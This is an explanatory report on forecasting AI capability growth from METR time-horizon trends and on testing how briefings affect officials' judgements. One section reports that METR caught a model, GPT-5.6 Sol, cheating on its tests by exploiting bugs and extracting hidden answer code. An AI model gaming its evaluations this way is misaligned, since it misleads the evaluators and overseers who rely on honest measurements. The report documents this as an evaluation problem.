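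Progress over the same years looks very different on other measures. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's graph, and that a large improvement follows. Time horizons grew enormously between those two models. Perplexity is a poor substitute for time horizons because it leaves out everything a model gains from later training, but an official who has seen only OpenAI's graph could reasonably think that AI made no progress until 2026.

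### One threshold at three growth rates

Suppose an official asks when AI models will be able to complete a task that takes a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167 / 12)). The table counts from the start of February 2026 and uses METR's three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Days to 167 hours | Date | Growth in two years | Time horizon after two years |
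|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 340 | January 2027 | 300-fold | 3,600 hours, or 22 working months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 500 | June 2027 | 48-fold | 575 hours, or 3.4 working months |
| 197 days (since 2019) | 750 | February 2028 | 13-fold | 158 hours, or just under a working month |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to the 12 hours used here. A starting value 20% too high is 0.3 doublings ahead, so a briefer who copied an uncorrected value could give a date one to two months too early.

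The January doubling times also date from before the correction. The fastest rate gives 8.2 doublings in two years, and lowering only the last value by 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 92, a small change compared with the differences between the three rates.

### Why dates disagree less than sizes

The slowest doubling time in the table is 2.2 times the fastest, so the threshold takes 2.2 times as long to reach. The ratio is the same for any threshold, because the time to reach a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is the same at either rate.

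A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in time t, so an error in d changes the exponent. After two years, the fastest rate gives a time horizon 23 times as long as the slowest, and after four years about 530 times as long. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that with such growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode" and an average forecast may be of little use for decisions.

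Dates are easier to plan around than a range such as "between 13 and 300 times", which doesn't show when to be ready. An official who prepares for June 2027 will be five months late if the fastest rate is right and eight months early if the slowest is.

But a range of dates can also look more certain than it is. The table treats the starting value as exact, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model starting at 66 hours needs 1.3 doublings to reach a working month, and at the middle rate it would have got there in July 2026. A model starting at 5.3 hours needs five doublings, which moves the date to November 2027 at the middle rate, or October 2028 at the slowest. A briefer should calculate the dates from both ends of the interval before deciding how wide a range to print.

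### If the doubling time changes along the way

A constant doubling time is an assumption. Each doubling may take less time than the last if AI helps researchers build better AI, or more time if ideas become harder to find or money runs short. The next table starts with a doubling time of 131 days and changes it by 10% at each doubling, using the same formula as the example for interactive models.

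| Each doubling takes | Days to 167 hours | Date | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 430 | April 2027 | 215-fold |
| The same time | 500 | June 2027 | 48-fold |
| 10% more time than the last | 570 | August 2027 | 25-fold |

Over this distance, a feedback loop or a slowdown of this strength moves the date by about ten weeks, which is less than the effect of choosing between METR's three rates. For distant thresholds, the two effects become equally important. After ten doublings, the time horizon would be about 12,000 hours, or six working years. The paths in this table would reach it after 850, 1,310 and 2,080 days, and METR's constant rates give almost the same range, from 890 to 1,970 days.

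A briefing about the next year can concentrate on the growth rate, but one covering five years also has to explain why growth might speed up or slow down.

### The sigmoid dispute

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the best-known argument for an early slowdown. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster until an inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. Their fit puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

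METR prefers an exponential curve, having found that it fits models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the sigmoid because it sees no evidence that growth is slowing, and because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The two teams also measure errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so an estimate of double the measured horizon counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the time horizons without taking logarithms. The same mistake is then an error of 4 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon and 150 minutes for one with a 150-minute horizon. Squaring the errors makes the larger one count about 1,400 times as much, so the most recent models largely determine the curve.

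The sigmoid had a far lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised a different one, and they judged both curves on the data used to fit them. They say that levelling off and continued exponential growth are both plausible.

A sigmoid reaches half of its ceiling at its inflection point. The simple sigmoid's inflection point is in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours on METR's original tests, so the curve should level off at about three or four hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

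Ge and colleagues propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an AI model's basic ability by the gains from training it to reason step by step, and uses a separate sigmoid for each. Basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially counts against the second model, but a few months is too short a period to test it well.

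The reasoning behind this second model matters more than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the one before, can look exponential until the last one flattens. If AI has progressed this way, the exponential trend will continue only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. An official who expects a plateau may have this in mind, so a briefer should respond by discussing what the next source of progress might be.

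### Few long tasks, and a model that cheated

METR's tests also become less reliable as models improve. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so nobody could have used it to confirm that a model had reached the 167-hour threshold.

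Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR replaced its original suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the worked example, that revision alone moves the projected date for a working month from October 2027 to June 2027.

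Cheating can cause an even larger difference. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts.

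That range covers 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of growth at the middle rate. Someone could quote only the lower figure and claim that progress had stopped since February, or quote only the higher one and claim that models had already passed a working month. A briefer should give both figures and explain why they differ, or leave this model out of the trend.

### Task length and useful work

Even a reliable time horizon of 167 hours would not mean that AI could do a month of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The human times come from people who, like new employees, know little about the project, and METR thinks a professional who knows it would often be faster. A month-long task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

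The 50% success rate is easy to misunderstand too. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't assume that running the model twice on the same task will produce one success.

Almost all the tasks come from software and AI research. METR looked at other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Epoch AI found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

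Data from inside AI companies allow a comparison with ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help. In its more detailed breakdown, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from OpenAI's published percentages. They assume that success rates fall with task length along the same kind of curve METR uses, and that the typical task in each group is at the midpoint of that group's range on a logarithmic scale.

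| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Two points are too few for a proper fit, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the tasks. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. Still, the calculation shows how two people can use the same data to argue that progress is rapid or slow, depending on which success rate they choose.

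Naam emphasises the 80% time horizon, which he calculates as about nine minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives values 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work.

A forecast depends heavily on whether that gap is constant. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, the growth rate would be the same, but models would reach any given level five doublings later, or about 22 months at the middle rate. Naam believes the gap is widening. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer, and the briefer needs a separate trend for it.

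### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

An official may care more about whether AI is speeding up AI research than about the length of tasks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This share cannot keep doubling because it is capped at 100%, and it does not measure how much sooner the next model will be ready.

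For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

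The estimate depends on which models and methods METR used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models make the acceleration clear, but outsiders can't examine them.

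Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Naam mentions a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

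If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and it stays at the new speed, the doubling time halves and growth is exponential again, only steeper. A self-sustaining feedback loop also requires each improvement to speed up research enough that the next one arrives sooner still, as in the row of the earlier table where each doubling takes 10% less time.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster algorithms must improve for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. For instance, if they used to provide half of the growth, they now have to provide three times as much as before. Cotra estimates a two- to threefold increase, allowing for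 uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their working speed does not double the number of useful discoveries. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power matter equally, and the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new speed. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies effective labour about tenfold.

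That is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. The staff had answered quickly, and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

If AI's help grows faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling takes less time. If it grows more slowly, progress slows again, even as AI does more of the research. Cotra warns that extrapolating the acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Genewein and colleagues expect limits to eventually turn any runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when. Because the evidence is divided, a briefing should show a path that speeds up and one that slows down, and list the observations that would support each.

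### Rewriting a published claim

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, project that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". They worry that society and policymakers will underestimate how quickly AI is changing. They get the 5,000 figure by extending METR's 80% time horizons at one doubling about every seven months. The arithmetic is sound, because a factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which would take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. They also say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real tasks.

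The phrase "more capable" is a problem because a task that takes 5,000 times as long is not necessarily 5,000 times as difficult or as useful. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of change. News coverage also equates task length with ability. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes METR's trend as AI becoming twice as good about every seven months.

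The claim "5,000 times more capable" gives a very different impression when converted into task length. GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and 5,000 times that is 292 hours, or less than two working months. The tasks would be shorter at 80% success. Completing tasks of this length would be an important ability, but few readers would guess it from the original wording.

The speed implied by the claim is also less extreme than it sounds. Models' time horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 292 hours in March 2027 at METR's fastest rate, or in July 2028 at its slowest. A reader could therefore overreact to the multiple and still underestimate how soon the underlying change would come. The multiple also depends heavily on the test suite. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on METR's original suite and 61 times as long on the revised one.

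A version for a briefing might read:

> According to METR, one of the best AI models of February 2026 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, succeeding roughly half the time. If growth continues at a rate between the slowest and fastest that METR has reported, models will manage tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) between January 2027 and February 2028. Errors in the starting figure could widen that range. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, and models do less well at ordinary work. At the slowest rate, models would manage 48-hour tasks by March 2027. If METR's whole confidence interval for the best model is below 48 hours that month, growth has slowed and we will revise these dates.

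This version is longer, but an official can check it. The threshold replaces an undefined ability with a task length, and the range shows how much the date depends on the growth rate. The wording is an inference from the epidemic experiments, none of which used a range of dates or an uncertain growth rate.

The condition refers to the whole interval because a single low estimate could easily be noise. It also requires tests with enough tasks longer than 48 hours, which METR's January suite lacks. If METR publishes no suitable measurement by March, the condition has not been met, and the briefer should say that the trend remains unconfirmed. Public results could also fall behind the trend because companies withhold their strongest models, which would be a slowdown in releases but not necessarily in research.

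A briefing should also include a condition for faster growth, because without one officials would only revise their expectations downwards. At the fastest rate, the time horizon would be about 260 hours in March 2027, so an interval entirely above that would be a reason to bring the dates forward.

A threshold of one working month won't suit every decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their longer timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, may be a better threshold for an official who wants warning before the first of these happens. Going from 12 hours to 80 takes 2.7 doublings, which would be complete in October 2026 at the fastest rate, January 2027 at the middle one and July 2027 at the slowest.

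People can disagree about whether a condition has been met, even if it was written in advance. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In November 2026 the company said it might be about to meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a related early-warning threshold by July. A briefer can avoid some of this disagreement by naming the test, the date and the person who will decide.

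## Testing a briefing for underreaction and overreaction

An accurate, carefully worded briefing can still make its readers' judgments worse. Testing for this means giving the briefing to some people and a different text to others, then comparing their answers. Researchers have begun to run such tests on messages about AI, but most of them measured whether people became more worried or more supportive of a policy, so a briefing that causes overreaction would look like a success.

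### Experiments with AI timelines and forecasts

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing a threshold date. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups each read one date, 2026, 2030 or 2060, for the arrival of AI able to replace workers in many professions, and a control group read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because readers found it more believable than the nearer ones. The dates hardly changed people's policy preferences.

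The same release also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The article's abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that they generally did not increase anxiety, although the three dates taken together raised concern about unemployment. Participants saw a date but no growth rate, so they had nothing to compound. A date might work better when readers can check how the briefer reached it, but the experiment suggests that people may dismiss a very early one.

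Political messages have had clearer effects. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted the government to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

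*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 in which 10,800 people saw news headlines. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

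Experiments with professionals are rarer. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked German tax advisers what share of the work in their profession could be automated. They then showed a randomly selected group a government institute's figures, which ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. The advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw the figures raised their estimates. They also planned more training, but did not change their hiring plans or the number of vacancies they advertised. The figures describe what is technically possible, so an adviser could believe them and still reasonably keep hiring clerks.

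In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave each of 111 AI experts one of four texts at random. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of AI's near future. The experts' beliefs did not change significantly, but with about 28 people per text, Field could have detected only a very large change.

None of these experiments tested a remedy for exponential growth bias on AI data, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Some experiments have yet to report results. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a trial on beliefs about technological progress that was due to end in September 2026, but what participants see is hidden in the public entry. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing workers or making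 them more productive. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered a comparison of six short information modules with a control group. Neither of the last two designs mentions compounding.

### Why a higher estimate proves little

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The average probability they gave to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their average confidence in that answer rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

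Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but a bad argument delivered well could have produced the same rise. Nobody knows the correct probability, so the survey could not show whether the audience's estimates had become more accurate. Without a control group, it also could not separate the effect of the talk from the effect of being asked twice. Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

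*Effective AI Outreach*, a post about a pilot campaign, counts it as a success that 79% of respondents reported more concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with the material. By that measure, the material would fail if it corrected a reader's exaggerated fears.

### The discrimination test

A researcher can test whether readers have learned to recognise compounding or merely to guess high by showing everyone three invented series and asking for each one's value two years ahead. All three are at 112 today, and a good briefing should raise estimates only for the one that grows exponentially.

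| Series | Last five half-yearly values | Correct value in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7, 14, 28, 56, 112 | 1,792 |
| Linear | 32, 52, 72, 92, 112 | 192 |
| Levelling off | 16, 32, 64, 96, 112 | 127 |

The levelling-off series doubles twice and then closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling of 128 every six months. The researcher should print each rule under its series, because otherwise several continuations would be defensible. A version without the rules is closer to real AI data, but it tests both whether people recognise a pattern and whether they can continue it.

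For each series, the researcher subtracts the control group's mean error in doublings from the briefed group's. Suppose two briefings both raise estimates of the exponential series by 1.5 doublings. The first doesn't change estimates of the other two series, while the second raises each of them by a full doubling. If the control group had those two series right, readers of the second briefing expect 384 instead of 192 for the linear series, and 254 for a quantity that can never pass 128. In a study that asked only about the exponential series, the two briefings would score the same.

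The test relies on people doing well on the linear and levelling-off series without help. If the control group's estimates for those series are too high, a good briefing should lower them. The American video on compound interest, which shifted choices without improving them, would probably have failed this test.

### Scores that count errors in both directions

The mean signed error of a group's estimates, measured in doublings, shows whether the group tends to guess too low or too high. The mean absolute error ignores the sign of each error and shows how far people are from the correct value on average. A briefing should bring both closer to zero.

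Participants should also give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Its width in doublings is log₂(high / low). Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the correct value, which should be about 80%. Neither figure is enough alone, since a range from one minute to a thousand years always contains the answer. Statisticians combine them in an interval score, where lower is better:

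score = width + 10 × distance by which the range misses

The distance is measured in doublings and is zero if the range contains the answer. The factor of 10 is specific to 80% ranges and means that people can't expect to improve their score by stating a wider or narrower range than they believe.

Coverage is hard to judge from real AI forecasts. If 40 officials each give a range for the same time horizon, one surprising model can put the outcome outside nearly every range. The researcher needs many separate questions or invented series with known answers.

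The last score measures how people respond when a new result breaks the trend. Suppose participants learn that growth has an 80% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of having stopped. Then a low measurement arrives. Measurements that low occur 10% of the time if growth continues and 80% of the time if it has stopped. The chance that growth continues is now

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 1/3

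Someone who still says 75% is sticking too closely to the trend, and someone who says 5% has overreacted to one measurement. Half the participants should get a surprisingly high result instead, since a briefing could make people accept results above the trend more readily than results below it.

A test with real AI data needs a new result that participants consider informative. In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters agreed they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration would be 20.5% and superforecasters' 18%. A surprising result can also come out during a survey, as METR's Mythos result did during the Forecasting Research Institute's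 spring survey. Surveying the earlier respondents again would have shown how much their forecasts changed.

### Six invented answers

Six officials each estimate a time horizon before and after a briefing. The correct value, at the stated growth rate, is 32 hours.

| Official | Before | Error in doublings | After | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 hours | −2 | 8 hours | −2 |
| B | 8 hours | −2 | 8 hours | −2 |
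| C | 16 hours | −1 | 16 hours | −1 |
| D | 16 hours | −1 | 64 hours | +1 |
| E | 16 hours | −1 | 128 hours | +2 |
| F | 16 hours | −1 | 128 hours | +2 |
| Mean signed error | | −1.33 | | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.33 | | 1.67 |

The average bias has disappeared, but nobody's answer has improved. Three officials ignored the briefing and three now overestimate, two of them by more than they had underestimated before. The share who underestimate has halved, so the briefing would also look successful on the one-sided score that Schonger and Sele used.

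The officials' ranges can show further harm from the briefing. Suppose that before it, each official gave a range from a fifth of their estimate to five times it. All six ranges contained 32 hours, and the average interval score was 4.6. After the briefing, they feel more certain, as the Harvard audience did, and narrow their ranges to between two thirds of their estimate and one and a half times it. None of the new ranges contains 32 hours, and the average score worsens to 12.0.

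### From estimates to decisions

To measure decisions as well as estimates, the researcher can list several actions and ask at what time horizon, if any, the official would start each one. The list should include both small, reversible steps, such as assigning someone to follow the measurements or drafting rules without enacting them, and major steps that are hard to undo, such as closing a training programme.

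The answers can be checked against the official's own beliefs. If a measure must be ready when the horizon reaches X and takes a time L to prepare, work should begin when the horizon is

X · 2^(−L/d)

where d is the doubling time. Suppose a department wants rules in force by the time the horizon reaches 160 hours, and needs a year to write them. With a doubling time of six months it should begin at 40 hours, and with four months at 20 hours. An official who moves the starting point from 40 hours to 20 on learning that growth is faster has reacted correctly. One who moves it to 5 hours would begin eight months earlier than the department needs.

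Whether an official should act depends on cost as well as timing. An action that costs C and prevents a loss of B if the trend continues is worth taking when the probability that it continues exceeds C / B. A step that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 is justified at any probability above 5%, while one that costs 10 to prevent the same loss needs a probability above 50%. An official who puts the probability at 30% should therefore take the cheaper step but not the costlier one. If a briefing makes officials readier to take both while their stated probability stays at 30%, it has made them more alarmed without improving their judgement.

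The researcher should ask readers for their reasons before scoring inaction as an error. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise fast but human-level AI to come late, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to human-level AI.

Stated intentions also need to be checked against behavior. About 43% of the participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did. Brüll and colleagues compared advisers' plans with real job advertisements. The researcher could record whether officials sign up for the next quarterly update, or whether AI appears on their department's agenda within three months.

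### A trial for officials and researchers

Both groups should receive the same AI data in texts of the same length. The control group reads growth as a monthly percentage, while the other group reads a doubling time, a range of threshold dates and the conditions for revising them. Any difference between the groups then comes from the presentation, not from the news about AI. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed some of their 2,000 managers a placebo video in place of the information. This design also measures the effect of the information itself, but it requires a third group, which a small panel has too few people for.

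1. Everyone answers one compounding question and gives their own forecast with an 80% range.
2. The researcher randomly assigns each person to a text, which they read for ten minutes.
3. Participants take the discrimination test, choose their action thresholds and respond to a new data point that the researcher openly labels as invented.
4. Four weeks later they answer similar questions with new numbers and without the text. Afterwards the control group receives whichever version worked better.

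The main result could be the share of people whose answer to a compounding question lies within one doubling of the correct value, in either direction. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups and p is their average, the number of people needed per group is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). To detect a rise from 40% to 60%, n is 97.

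The test has to start with more people than it needs at the end, because some will miss the retest. Kestin and Soares could match only 89 of the 129 people who had answered their first survey, a 31% loss in a single evening. Allowing for a 30% loss raises the starting number to 139 per group, or 278 in total. If researchers respond at the rate Field achieved (111 out of 1,090), about 2,700 of them will need invitations.

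Most AI researchers can calculate compound growth, so their version of the test should focus on ranges, the series that levels off and the new data point. They can also forecast several real measurements due within the next few months.

Officials are harder to recruit. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, so recruiting them is possible, but a single ministry may provide only 40 people. With 20 in each group, the trial would have 80% power only for differences of about 43 percentage points or more. It would have a 24% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and the 95% confidence interval around its result would extend about 31 points either way.

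A panel of 40 would very probably be enough to detect a 70-point effect, which the two Swiss frames produced together, but probably not the 24-point effect of the doubling time alone.

Measuring the error in doublings makes better use of a small panel than counting successes. If errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, a test with 20 people per group can detect a difference of 1.3 doublings. Adjusting for each person's answer before the briefing lowers this to about 0.95 if the two answers correlate at 0.7. A panel of 40 can therefore detect a large improvement from a briefing, and it will reveal sentences that officials misread. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the two versions are equally good. Five ministries using the same materials could combine their results to get 100 people per group.

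### Choosing a frame for its effect on support

A trial that measures support for a policy shows the briefer which wording produces more support, and the briefer may be tempted to use that wording. There is a serious case for doing so in an emergency. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022) attribute many countries' late response to Covid-19 partly to policymakers' exponential growth bias, and argue that delay is especially deadly when a threat grows exponentially. A briefer who could bring a lockdown forward by a week with a more alarming chart might feel obliged to use it.

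Advocates also point out that governments respond to public demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for engaging the public in the risks of AI for this reason, and looks for the messages that mobilise people best. No presentation is perfectly neutral, so a briefing will influence support even if the briefer refuses to consider that effect.

The argument is weak because it assumes the briefer is right about the emergency. In an epidemic, hospital admissions can confirm or refute that within weeks. But officials disagree about AI's growth rate and its consequences, and a briefer who chooses a frame for its effect decides the question for them without their knowledge. Opponents can use the same method. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about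 AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. If both sides choose frames this way, officials learn only which side is more persuasive. They may also stop trusting briefings altogether once a dramatic projection proves wrong.

A briefer can check the text by imagining that the official asks why it gives a doubling time. The briefer could explain in a footnote that people estimate growth more accurately with one, but could not write there that it made people seven points more likely to support the briefer's bill. The briefer should therefore use the frame that does best on the two-sided scores. A briefer who believes the situation is urgent should say so in a separate recommendation, with reasons that the official can dispute.

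Officials can also make their decisions less susceptible to framing. Teichman and Zamir propose institutions that replace politicians' intuitive judgements with structured procedures using evidence and mathematical models. For AI, a department could decide, before seeing the next briefing, which measurements would trigger which actions.
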